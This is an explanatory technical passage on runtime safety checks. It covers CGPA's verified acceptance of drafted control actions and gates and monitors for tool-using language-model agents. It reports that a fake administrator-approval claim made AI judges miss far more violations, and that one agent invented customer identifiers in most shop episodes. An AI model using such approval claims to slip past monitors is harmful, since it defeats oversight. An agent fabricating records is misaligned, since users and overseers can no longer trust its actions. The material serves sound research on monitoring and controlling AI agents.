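CGPA adapts speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by large language models. These models generate text in small units called tokens, normally running once per token. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them in a single parallel run. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the method keeps the token if q is at most p, and otherwise keeps it with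 probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from an adjusted distribution.

The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, however bad the small model is. A bad small model only reduces the speed. If each drafted token passes independently with probability a, a draft of m tokens yields on average

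$$\frac{1-a^{m+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens per run of the large model. With five drafted tokens, this is about 3.7 for a = 0.8 but only 1.25 for a = 0.2. In practice, the method made a model with 11 billion parameters two to three times faster.

Like speculative decoding, CGPA drafts, checks and accepts a prefix. Speculative decoding runs the large model on every draft, so the output is as good as the large model's own. But CGPA can accept a prefix without running the fallback controller. It relies on a fast safety check and a cost estimate, so the applied actions can differ from the fallback's and have a higher cost. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) is closer to speculative decoding and commits only when a predicted action matches the real one. A³, from Chen and colleagues, also borrows from speculative decoding but has no separate safety check.

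### The acceptance rule

In state s, the agent proposes K actions. The verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first transition that breaks a constraint. For each prefix that ends before that point, CGPA then tests whether

$$g + \hat{V}(s_{\text{end}}) \le \hat{V}(s) + \tau\,|\hat{V}(s)|$$

Here g is the cost of the prefix, and V̂ estimates the cost of finishing the task from a given state using only the fallback controller. The left side is the cost of executing the prefix and then handing over to the fallback controller. The right side is the cost of handing over immediately, plus an allowance set by the tolerance τ. CGPA commits to the longest prefix that passes. If none passes, it uses the fallback controller for one action and then gets a new draft from the agent.

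Suppose handing over now would cost 100 and τ is 0.05, so the limit is 105. The agent proposes three actions, all of them safe:

| Prefix | Cost of the prefix | Estimated cost of the rest | Total | Within 105? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 10 | 92 | 102 | Yes |
| 2 actions | 22 | 82 | 104 | Yes |
| 3 actions | 35 | 73 | 108 | No |

CGPA commits to two actions. Stopping after one would have a lower cost, but the rule allows a little extra cost to delay the next decision. After the second action, CGPA starts again from a state with an estimated cost of 82 and a new allowance of 4.1.

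The cost test uses only the total at the end of a prefix. If the totals for the one-, two- and three-action prefixes were 102, 108 and 104, CGPA would commit to all three actions, even though the two-action prefix fails the test. The safety check is stricter, because an unsafe second action rules out every longer prefix.

Because the two tests are separate, errors in V̂ can raise the task's cost but cannot cause a violation. If safety also depended on a learned estimate, a small error could let an unsafe action through. In robotics, *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) also judges prefixes by where they lead, but it relies on predictions both for the consequences of each candidate prefix and for whether the robot could still complete the task afterwards.

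### How the allowances add up

The rule also limits the cost of a whole episode. Suppose for now that the estimate is exact, and write V for the true remaining cost under the fallback controller. If the i-th accepted prefix costs g_i and takes the system from state s_i to state s_{i+1}, the rule guarantees

$$g_i \le V(s_i) - V(s_{i+1}) + \tau V(s_i)$$

In the example, suppose CGPA completes the task with three prefixes:

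| Prefix | Remaining cost at the start | Cost of the prefix | Remaining cost at the end | Extra cost | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 22 | 82 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 82 | 45 | 40 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Third | 40 | 41 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The total cost is 22 + 45 + 41 = 108, compared with 100 for the fallback controller. The remaining cost falls by 18, then 42, then 40. These drops add up to the original 100 wherever the prefixes begin and end, because the intermediate values, here 82 and 40, are each added once and subtracted once (a telescoping sum). The total can therefore exceed 100 by at most the sum of the allowances, here 11.1.

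The estimate V̂ is not exact in practice. Suppose it is never wrong by more than ε at the start or end of an accepted prefix. The starting value may then be ε too high, the end value ε too low, and the allowance τε too large. Adding these errors gives the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove:

$$J_{\text{CGPA}} - J_F \le \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \tau V(s_i) + (2+\tau)\,\varepsilon\,|\mathcal{A}| + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{R}} \rho_j$$

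J_CGPA and J_F are the episode's costs under CGPA and under the fallback controller alone. The set 𝒜 contains the accepted prefixes, |𝒜| is their number, and ℛ contains the steps at which the fallback controller acted. For each step j in ℛ, ρ_j is the amount by which the step's cost exceeds the cost assumed in V. It is zero if the fallback controller plans over the same remaining time that V covers.

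The error term grows with the number of accepted prefixes, not with their length. The inequality uses estimates only at a prefix's two ends, because the simulation supplies the cost of the actions in between. With ε = 1 and τ = 0.05, one prefix of ten actions adds at most 2.05 to the bound, while ten prefixes of one action add at most 20.5.

That second figure is higher than it needs to be if the ten prefixes follow one another directly. The end of one prefix is then the start of the next, so the same estimate is added once and subtracted once, and its error cancels too. The only errors left are those at the start of the first prefix, at the end of the last, and in the allowances, which add at most 2 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.5.

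### A 4% tolerance can permit 50% regret

The allowance is a share of the whole remaining cost, and CGPA renews it after every prefix. Suppose a task takes 24 steps and its remaining cost falls evenly from 100 to 0. If CGPA accepts 24 prefixes of one action each, with τ = 0.04 and an exact estimate, the allowances add up to

$$0.04 \times \left(100 + 95.8 + 91.7 + \dots + 4.2\right) = 50$$

The bound therefore permits a regret of 50%, compared with 14% for six prefixes of four actions. To limit regret to 5% even with one-action prefixes, the designer would have to set τ to 0.004.

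Older methods avoid this accumulation. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, studied controllers that execute several planned actions before planning again. They require the remaining cost to fall by at least a fixed fraction of what each group of actions costs. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Self-Triggered Markov Decision Processes*, hold one action for as long as possible under a similar condition. Leaving out discounting, it is

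$$g + \alpha V(s_{\text{end}}) \le \alpha V(s)$$

where α is at least 1. Summing this over an episode gives a total cost of at most α times the starting value V(s₀), however many times the system makes a new decision. With α = 1.05, the extra cost can never exceed 5%.

The drawback is that such a rule accepts fewer prefixes. In the three-action example, the first action costs 10 and lowers the remaining cost by 8, so with α = 1.05 it may cost at most 8.4. The rule rejects it, along with both longer prefixes, and the system must call the fallback controller. Huang and Zhu's allowance is 5% of the amount by which a prefix lowers the remaining cost, whereas CGPA's is 5% of the entire remaining cost.

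### Calibrating the cost estimate

The bound is useful in advance only if ε is known. Zhou and colleagues compute V̂ with a neural network that outputs five percentiles of the remaining cost, from the 10th to the 90th. They use the median as the estimate and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles to indicate how uncertain it is. Since this gap may also be wrong, they correct it with conformal prediction, the method described earlier for turning past errors into a bound on the next one.

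They first run the fallback controller alone and record the true remaining cost y at 408 states. Each state s then gets the score

$$r = \frac{|y - \hat{V}_{0.5}(s)|}{\hat{V}_{0.9}(s) - \hat{V}_{0.1}(s)}$$

which is the size of the error measured in gaps. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain which score to use as the limit. With n scores and an allowed error rate η, it is number (n + 1)(1 − η) in ascending order, rounded up. For 408 scores and an error rate of 10%, this is the 369th.

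In the battery task, that score was 4.32, so the estimated error ε(s) is 4.32 times the network's gap at s. For an error rate of 20%, the multiplier was 4.10. If the network's percentiles were accurate and roughly symmetric around the median, a multiplier of about 0.5 would have been enough, since 80% of the true costs would lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The actual multiplier was larger partly because the training penalises wide gaps. Halving every gap doubles every score, so the calibrated error stays the same.

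The calibrated version of CGPA assumes the worst-case error at both ends of a prefix, adding ε(s_end) to the left side of the rule and subtracting ε(s) from the right. If both errors are 1 in the three-action example, the totals become 103, 105 and 109, and the limit falls to 104, so CGPA commits to one action instead of two. If both are 2, the lowest total is 104 and the limit is 103, so CGPA calls the fallback controller.

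A guarantee about a whole episode requires all the estimates that CGPA relies on to be within their error bands at once. An episode of T steps has at most T + 1 states where a prefix can begin or end, so if each estimate fails with probability at most δ/(T + 1), they all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 24-step episode and δ = 10%, each estimate may fail at most 0.4% of the time. The published bands have error rates of 10% and 20% per state. Over 25 states, even the 10% rate adds up to 250%, so these bands do not provide the episode guarantee that the theorem describes. With 408 scores, an error rate of 0.4% is just attainable by using the largest score as the multiplier, but δ = 5% would require at least 499 scores.

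### States that the fallback controller never visits

The calibration also assumes that the recorded states and the states CGPA later encounters are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This is doubtful, because the recorded states come from runs of the fallback controller alone. For example, if that controller always charges the battery overnight but the agent's proposals leave it empty by morning, the calibration data contain no mornings with an empty battery, and the estimate could be badly wrong in those states.

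Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, point out that earlier conformal guarantees don't cover many of the shifts a system causes by its own actions. They prove that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any distribution, though the most general version requires far too much computation to use. Practical corrections require knowing how the old and new distributions are related, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as difficult to evaluate when the data have many dimensions. When a guarantee fails, intervals can contain the true value much less often than intended, as happened over a long period with the 90% intervals in an example from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022).

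The acceptance rule makes the problem worse, because it favours prefixes whose end state has a low estimated cost, including those where the estimate is too low. A band that covers 90% of all states may therefore cover a smaller share of the states CGPA selects. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the conformal guarantee holds only on average, and that simple versions can cover hard cases less often than the target rate.

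The earlier bound with a fixed ε does not need exchangeability. After an episode, an engineer can calculate the cost the fallback controller would have incurred from each state where a prefix began or ended, measure the errors and check the bound. But this check gives no assurance about the next episode.

### The battery experiment

Zhou and colleagues' main test used a household battery over 24 time steps, with a linear program as the fallback controller and τ = 0.04. A simple forecast-based rule proposed four actions at a time. The table shows results for 100 episodes, with the 95th percentile in the last column.

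| Acceptance rule | Reduction in fallback calls | Mean regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every safe prefix | 100% | 44.5% | 58.2% |
| Learned cost test | 60.4% | 0.63% | 9.5% |
| Calibrated cost test | 37.2% | 0.02% | 4.7% |

None of the three rules led to a violation. The cost test removed nearly all the regret but lost about 40% of the savings, and the calibrated test lost more than 60%. Regret under the calibrated test was indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −0.5% to 0.6%). Some episodes had regret well above the average, and with the learned test one in twenty exceeded 9.5%.

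Most of the improvement comes from testing cost at all. In a separate set of 100 episodes, a table of values computed from forecasts had a mean regret of 1.5% and saved 61.7% of the calls, while the neural network had a mean regret of 0.5% and saved 63.1%.

The worst case of 24 one-action prefixes did not occur in these tests. In an audit of 30 episodes, the learned test accepted about five prefixes per episode, which covered 14.5 of the 24 steps. The tolerance τ still needs to be chosen carefully. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.12 increased median savings from 60% to 69% and median regret from 0.6% to 3.2%. At 0.20, savings reached 83%, but regret rose to 21%.

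CGPA was also compared with a method that accepts or rejects a whole plan. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, train a network to predict a controller's full sequence of actions. If the sequence breaks a constraint or costs more than a known safe plan, their method uses the safe plan instead. Zhou and colleagues applied both acceptance rules to the same network:

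| Acceptance rule | Reduction in fallback calls | Mean regret | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 100% | 2.3% | 48.0 |
| CGPA, τ = 0.04 | 86.6% | 0.8% | 11.4 |
| CGPA, τ = 0.40 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 6.9 |

CGPA had lower regret than the whole-plan method with the small tolerance. With the large one, it saved nearly as many fallback calls but had higher regret. It needed far fewer verifier calls in both settings. Which rule is better therefore depends on the resources each kind of call uses.

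### Better proposals save more calls

Zhou and colleagues tested how the savings depend on the agent by building an artificial one that proposed the fallback controller's action with probability q and a random feasible action otherwise. As q rose from 0 to 1, the savings rose from 24% to 90% and regret fell from 3.1% to 0.2%.

They also let six language models that were not trained for the task propose battery actions. With τ = 0.08, CGPA avoided 53% to 70% of fallback calls, with a mean regret of 2.0% to 9.4%. One model with 12 billion parameters violated a constraint in 98% of episodes when its actions went straight to the battery, and in none under CGPA. A model's size did not predict how many calls CGPA avoided. Proposals designed to break constraints or raise costs caused no violations either, but with some of them CGPA no longer avoided any fallback calls.

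Regret can also be negative. With τ = 0.12, a neural network trained on data from one season proposed actions for 18 days from another. CGPA's total costs were on average 13.7% lower than the fallback controller's, and it did better on 15 of the 18 days. The fallback controller replans at every step and uses only the first action of each plan, which evidently worked poorly on those days. The bound limits regret only from above, so it allows such gains.

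### Scheduling power stations

Saving calls matters more when each one takes a long time. In *unit commitment*, a grid operator decides which generators to run at each time so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Generators have minimum running and rest times, and the solver that handles these rules can take many seconds per decision. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 episodes of 48 steps with two sources of proposals, the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B and a simple rule that leaves the generators as they are.

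| Source of proposals | τ | Reduction in fallback calls | Mean speedup per episode | Speedup in total time | Mean regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 64.3% | 2.96 times | 2.02 times | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Leave unchanged | 0.04 | 63.6% | 1.79 times | 1.79 times | 1.5% | 1.8% |

There were no violations. The two speedups for Qwen3-8B differ because a few episodes with very large speedups raise the mean. For example, if one episode shrinks from 10 minutes to 1 and another from 100 minutes to 60, the speedups are 10 and 1.67, with a mean of 5.8. But the total time falls only from 110 minutes to 61, a speedup of 1.8. An operator who pays for computing time would care about the total.

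If all calls took equally long, avoiding 64.3% of them would make the system 2.8 times faster. The measured total speedup was only 2.02 times, so the remaining calls took longer than average.

The table favours the language model, because it had a much larger tolerance than the simple rule. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal tolerances, the speedups in total time were:

| τ | Qwen3-8B | Leave unchanged |
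|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.85 times | 1.79 times |
| 0.08 | 2.03 times | 1.78 times |
| 0.15 | 2.02 times | 1.79 times |

The language model was faster at every tolerance, but only by about 3% at the smallest. In the main comparison, its worst episode also had far higher regret than the simple rule's worst. On a second problem with 100 generators, the simple rule alone gave a speedup of 2.09 with 1.4% regret. Much of the benefit therefore does not require a language model.

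Two other ways to save time did not help much. An event-triggered controller was at most 1.07 times as fast as calling the fallback controller at every step. Starting the solver from the language model's proposal slowed it to 0.91 times its original speed.

Drafting also takes time, so the runtime formula from the earlier section needs a term for it. Qwen3-8B took about 0.23 seconds per decision, which hardly matters when the solver takes more than 11 seconds. With a solver that takes 10 milliseconds, the same drafts would make the system much slower.

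### Conditions for safety and savings

The regret bound limits extra task cost but not the number of fallback calls. If every draft fails, CGPA calls the fallback controller at every step and still satisfies the bound, with zero regret.

The safety guarantee still depends on an exact verifier and a fallback controller that always has an acceptable action. CGPA checks individual transitions, so it relies on the fallback condition to ensure that an acceptable action will remain available, which the safe set ensures in the definition of a safe prefix. Suppose a generator must stay off for six hours after it stops, and the grid needs it at 5 p.m. Stopping it at noon breaks no current rule, so CGPA can accept the action if the verifier tests only current rules. At 5 p.m., no schedule can meet demand. The designer has to make the verifier reject such actions or prove that the system can always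 recover from them.

CGPA's model also predicts a single next state for each action, with no disturbance. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues added random errors of up to 20% of the state's range to the battery verifier's predictions. No violations occurred, but the savings fell from 63.5% to 44.5% because the verifier rejected more prefixes. This is encouraging for that battery, but the theorem doesn't cover an inexact verifier, and systematic errors in one direction could be more harmful than random ones.

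These results come from one preprint, published in June 2026, and all its tasks concern energy. Besides the battery and the generators, Zhou and colleagues tested heating and cooling in a group of buildings, where the calibrated version had 1.0% regret and saved 57.5% of the calls. In such tasks, engineers can write the constraints and costs as formulas, and the solver's own model can serve as the verifier. Such an exact check would be much harder to build for a robot working near people.

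## Runtime checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent does tasks by calling tools, such as a file editor, a payment service or an email account. The model writes a call, a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the cycle repeats. Each call is a proposed action, so a runtime component can check the call before it takes effect, as a shield does.

### What changes when the action is a tool call

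The water tank's shield chose between two valve settings, but a language-model agent can write any text in an email or transfer any amount to any recipient, so no table can list the permitted tool calls. There is also usually no reliable model of what a call will lead to, such as how a customer will answer a message or what a downloaded script will do.

A safe replacement for a blocked action is also hard to find. A shield that blocks opening the valve can close it instead, but when a program blocks a transfer to Bob, no other transfer is obviously right. The program can take no action, which is usually harmless but leaves the task unfinished. An email can't be unsent, so the check has to run before the tool call.

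Some rules depend on what a text means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient, never exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one person, and send nothing after the user withdraws its access. A program can enforce the last two rules with a running total and a stored flag. Enforcing the first requires judging whether a message contains personal information, and that judgment can be wrong.

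### AgentSpec: rules that intercept calls

The most direct design lets people write the rules themselves. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for this. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response if all the conditions hold. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. If the agent tries to send $100 to an unknown recipient, the program pauses until the user approves or stops the transfer.

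AgentSpec can step in before a call, after a call has returned a result, or when the agent finishes. A rule can respond in four ways: end the task, ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the language model which rule it broke and let it plan a correction. All four rely on the rule, the code that tests its conditions, and the program that intercepts the call. Asking the user also relies on the user's judgement, and a correction relies on the same untrusted model that made the mistake.

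Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. In 58 of these, the program lacked the fault the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because those programs could do no harm.

For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. One rule allows the robot to pour water only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants, so it can't pour water onto a laptop. The rule also stops the robot from pouring water onto harmless objects that its author forgot to list. The checks take milliseconds, but writing the rules takes work. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented them in all eight.

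### ShieldAgent: rules from policy documents

*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes an agent that checks other agents against rules extracted from written policies, which many organisations already have. The rules consist of simple statements that can be true or false, such as "the user has confirmed the purchase". For each proposed action, ShieldAgent collects the relevant rules and looks up similar checks that worked before. Using those checks as examples, it writes a step-by-step plan for finding out which statements are true, then carries out the plan with a set of tools. It also stores the recent history of the interaction, because the user may have confirmed the purchase several steps earlier.

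This saves people from coding each condition by hand, but more components have to be correct. An error in extracting a rule, planning the check or deciding whether a statement is true can let a forbidden action through, even if the final logical step is sound. The check also establishes only whether an action complies, so after a refusal something else has to find an action that complies and serves the task.

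### SiLR: trying a call on a copy

Where a simulator exists, a program can test a tool call before allowing it. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model that operates a simulated power grid. The verifier copies the grid's current state, applies the proposed call to the copy and calculates which power lines would be overloaded. If the call passes, the program applies it to the grid itself. If not, the grid stays as it was and the model proposes another call, up to three per step. The simulator, the verifier and the tools' own checks are trusted, but the language model is not.

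SiLR is meant for a grid that already has overloaded lines and needs several actions to recover. A classical shield gives no guarantee outside its safe set, and a gate that admits only calls that end every overload at once would reject each useful first step. SiLR therefore admits calls that make progress. Let S(s) be the set of overloaded lines in state s and σᵢ(s) the size of the overload on line i. A call that leads to state s′ passes if

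$$S(s') \subseteq S(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_i(s') \le \max\big(1.05\,\sigma_i(s),\; \sigma_i(s)+0.001\big) \;\text{ for every } i \in S(s)$$

No new line may become overloaded, and no existing overload may grow by more than about 5%.

A simpler test that compares only the total overload can miss damage to a single line. If the overloads on two lines change from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one line's overload nearly doubles. Other single scores have the same problem. Suppose line A has an overload of 20 and line B has none in one state, while both have overloads of 9 in another. Moving from the first state to the second harms B, and moving back harms A. Any score must rank one state at least as good as the other, so a gate that uses only the score allows at least one of these moves.

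In 21 test episodes, the grid recovered every time with SiLR, 9 times with the best gate based on the total, and never with the gate that demanded full recovery at once. In a larger set of 120 episodes, it recovered 120, 96 and 0 times, respectively. The gate based on the total did worse because it accepted the first call that lowered the total, which could leave the grid in a state where the model made no further progress. SiLR refused some of these calls, and the model then found better ones.

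If the simulator predicts the grid exactly, no line that was fine at the start can become overloaded, even if an attacker controls the language model. But existing overloads can grow by up to 5% at every step, or by almost half over eight steps. Recovery isn't guaranteed, since the model can keep proposing calls that pass the check but change almost nothing. The method also needs tools whose effects a program can simulate. This grid can be simulated, and one check took at most 30 milliseconds, but nobody has a comparable simulator for how a person will respond to an email.

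### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Ray's theory, published in July 2026, concerns which rules any such gate can enforce. The gate sees the calls that have already taken effect and the newly proposed one, which it can allow, block or replace. It should prevent every sequence of calls that would break the rule and leave compliant sequences unchanged.

Ray proves that a gate can do both only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation has a *finite bad prefix*, a sequence of calls that nothing later can correct. With a daily limit of $500, a transfer of $300 followed by one of $250 to the same person is a bad prefix. The gate keeps a running total and blocks the second transfer.

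To prove the other direction, suppose some forbidden sequence has no bad prefix. After any number of calls in that sequence, the agent could still go on to comply, so the gate must allow every call, and therefore the whole forbidden sequence.

For example, no gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. A monitor could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation came and then release both, but Ray's gate must decide on each call when the agent proposes it. The gate could enforce "no other call between a payment and its confirmation", but an agent that never confirmed would then be stuck.

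Blocking a call is always safe in this theory, because a blocked call has no outside effect and so can't complete a bad prefix. That depends on Ray's rules being about the agent's own calls. Blocking can't guarantee a rule like "the server must never run out of disk space", which can be broken while the agent does nothing. The car on the cliff road had the same problem, since it keeps moving if the controller does nothing.

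The gate also needs enough memory to recognise bad prefixes, and correct answers to questions such as "does this message contain personal information?". Even with both, it can be impossible to analyse the rules in advance. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether those rules ever forbid anything. Ray describes a more limited language in which a program can determine this. Its counters only go up, and its rules compare them only with fixed numbers, which is enough to express spending limits and withdrawn access.

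### When the judge can be wrong

If a language model answers the gate's questions, the designer has to balance missing violations against blocking harmless calls. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones, and used conformal calibration to limit the share of missed violations. With a limit of 5%, the gate blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used. Sample size alone explains this, because a 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful examples and each calibration used only about half of the 35. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

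Calibrating a judge on ordinary examples also does not protect it against an attacker. At a fixed threshold, adding a short claim that an administrator had already approved the request raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

A gate's performance also depends on what the agent does after a block. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Logs recorded without a gate don't show this difference, so the designer has to test the agent with the gate on.

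Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without each of two gates. The gate with a small judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The gate with a larger judge blocked only 12% of calls and hardly affected task success, but 30 attacks still succeeded. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks. Another 5 succeeded only when it was on, because blocking had changed what the agent did next.

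### The verifier tax

A gate can reduce the number of completed tasks, as in Ray's results. The loss was smaller in the AgentSpec tests, where the robot's success rate on household tasks with no hazard fell from 58.6% to 54.3% when the rules were on.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) counts *safe successes*, tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule. The tasks come from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent must, for example, verify a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the strictest design, one language model plans, acts and checks its own calls against the rules. It can revise a rejected call, but if the verifier rejects three versions in a row, the program runs the last one anyway. This design therefore can't guarantee safety even with a perfect verifier, though the program ran a rejected call in only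 28 episodes.

The table compares this design with the same model acting without a verifier. Success rates are percentages, and the last column shows the ratio of text the model processed with the verifier to text it processed without one.

| Model and task | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 times |
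| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 times |

Safe success was already close to zero, and the verifier didn't reduce it in any of the four cases or raise it much. Sah and colleagues call the extra conversation and computing the "verifier tax", and part of it comes from the planning step, which the simple agent doesn't have.

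They report that the verifier caught as many as 94% of forbidden calls, and conclude that agents can't recover after a call is rejected. Their other figures support this conclusion only partly. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with no rejected calls or tool errors, 18.7% of those with only rejected calls, and 7.7% of those with both. These rates include unsafe successes, but they suggest that rejections alone did little to lower an already low success rate.

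The 94% figure probably doesn't cover every kind of violation either. In the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B made up a customer or order identifier in about 94% of all episodes. In one, when a customer was reluctant to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The strictest design intervened in fewer than half of the shop episodes, so many of these made-up identifiers must have passed the verifier. Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary program that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result.

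*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. The survey calls this gap the most consequential experimental finding in its field, but notes that the evidence comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

### Checking part of a plan and replanning

Dantas and colleagues place enforcing safety over whole plans, instead of single actions, among their highest-ranked problems. One approach is to check part of a plan before any of that part takes effect and, if it is refused, to replan from a state that is still safe.

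Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight, and the agent plans to cancel the old booking and then make a new one. A check that examines one call at a time allows the cancellation because the rules permit it. If the rules forbid the new booking because the customer's voucher has expired, the check blocks that call after the old booking is gone, and the customer has no flight. Checking both calls before either runs would find the problem, and the agent could look for another solution while the customer still had the old booking.

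This is the safe-prefix problem again, but it is harder here because later calls often depend on the results of earlier ones. The agent may not know the price of the new flight until it has searched for it. Because a search changes nothing, the agent can run it first and then submit the cancellation and the new booking for checking. If another customer could take the last seat before the booking goes through, the check has to allow for that. Sah and colleagues also suggest that a verifier that refuses should return a route to a permitted state. SiLR leaves the language model to find that route but tests each new proposal on the copy.

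### Accepting drafted calls that match the stronger model's

A small model can save time by drafting several tool calls for a larger one, as speculative decoding does with tokens. The guarantees depend on the criterion the system uses to accept the drafted calls.

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a small model's drafted call only if a large model would have made exactly the same one. The small model drafts two or three calls and tries them on a copy of the environment. The large model then writes, in parallel, its own next call for each resulting situation. The system keeps the drafts up to the first mismatch, where it uses the large model's call instead.

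Because the large model still writes every call, time is saved only by working on several at once. If a round adds c steps on average, the speedup is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\beta + D}$$

where β is the time spent waiting for the large model and D is the time spent drafting, both measured in ordinary steps of the large model. With c = 2, β = 1.1 and D = 0.2, the agent is about 1.5 times as fast. A better drafter can therefore be slower overall. When the large model Qwen3-32B drafted for itself without its usual reasoning, the speedup on two planning benchmarks was only 1.13 to 1.16, because drafting took too long. A drafter with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the large model's past calls, made agents 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast across four benchmarks and two large models.

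*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead saves time on slow tools. In its records of coding agents, 17% of tool calls took at least a second, and these made up 97% of tool time. The system predicts a slow call and starts running it early in an isolated copy of the file system. It uses the result only if the agent later makes exactly that call and the original files haven't changed. It doesn't have to predict the calls in between, which helps because the chance of predicting a whole sequence fell from 20.9% for one call to 1.2% for five. The system also guesses the results of slow calls so that the agent can continue, and discards the work the agent does after a guess unless the guess was exactly right.

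Chen and colleagues replayed recorded runs and found that the method cut average completion time by 11.8% with a slow language model and 32.5% with a very fast one. The method excludes effects it can't isolate, so it would not send an email early.

Both methods preserve the large model's choices, including its mistakes. If the large model would pay a fraudulent invoice and the small model drafts the same payment, the two match and the system pays it.

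### Accepting drafted calls that the stronger model approves

Several different tool calls can be reasonable, so requiring an exact match throws away useful drafts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, let a large model judge whether each drafted step is valid. In their SpecAgent system, a small model runs searches and other read-only calls immediately but stops before the first call that would change anything. The large model reads the whole draft, accepts the longest part it considers valid and replaces the first step it rejects. A large model can read a draft much faster than it can write one.

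| Benchmark | Success, small model (%) | Success, large model (%) | Success, SpecAgent (%) | Time compared with large model | Computation compared with large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 80.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 41% | 130% |
| Retail service | 80.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 54% | 138% |
| Business workflows | 6.8 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 57% | 138% |
| Food delivery | 34.0 | 48.0 | 44.5 | 69% | 187% |

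SpecAgent saved time on all four benchmarks but needed more computation, because the large model processes the conversation again at each review. Success on the retail tasks fell to 82.5% when SpecAgent accepted only the exact step the large model would have taken. In another test, the small model ran on a local computer and was about as slow as the large model in the cloud, so SpecAgent reduced the bill for the large model but saved no time.

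Holding back calls that change something is a useful precaution because they can damage the database, while a mistaken search cannot. But the large model could be wrong to approve a call, and nobody reviews the replacement calls it writes. Read-only calls can also break rules. For example, a web search containing a customer's medical history sends private information to another company.

### Accepting drafted calls that satisfy explicit constraints

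Only a check against explicit constraints can guarantee safety. CGPA applies such a check to batteries and power stations, and adds a limit on cost. For tool calls, Ray's theorem provides the guarantee for rules whose bad prefixes the gate can recognise.

Suppose the daily limit for one recipient is $500, and a small model drafts three transfers of $200 each to that recipient. All three would go through if the large model would have written the same transfers, or if it read the draft and judged it sensible. A gate that keeps a running total accepts the first two and blocks the third, whichever model wrote them. The gate doesn't need a model of the bank, because the rule depends only on the calls.

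Such a gate can work with either way of saving time. The system would first decide which drafted calls to accept, by matching or by approval, and the gate would then check each accepted call before it took effect. However, the gate guarantees only that calls follow its rules. It allows a $200 transfer to the wrong Bob because the amount is within the limit.
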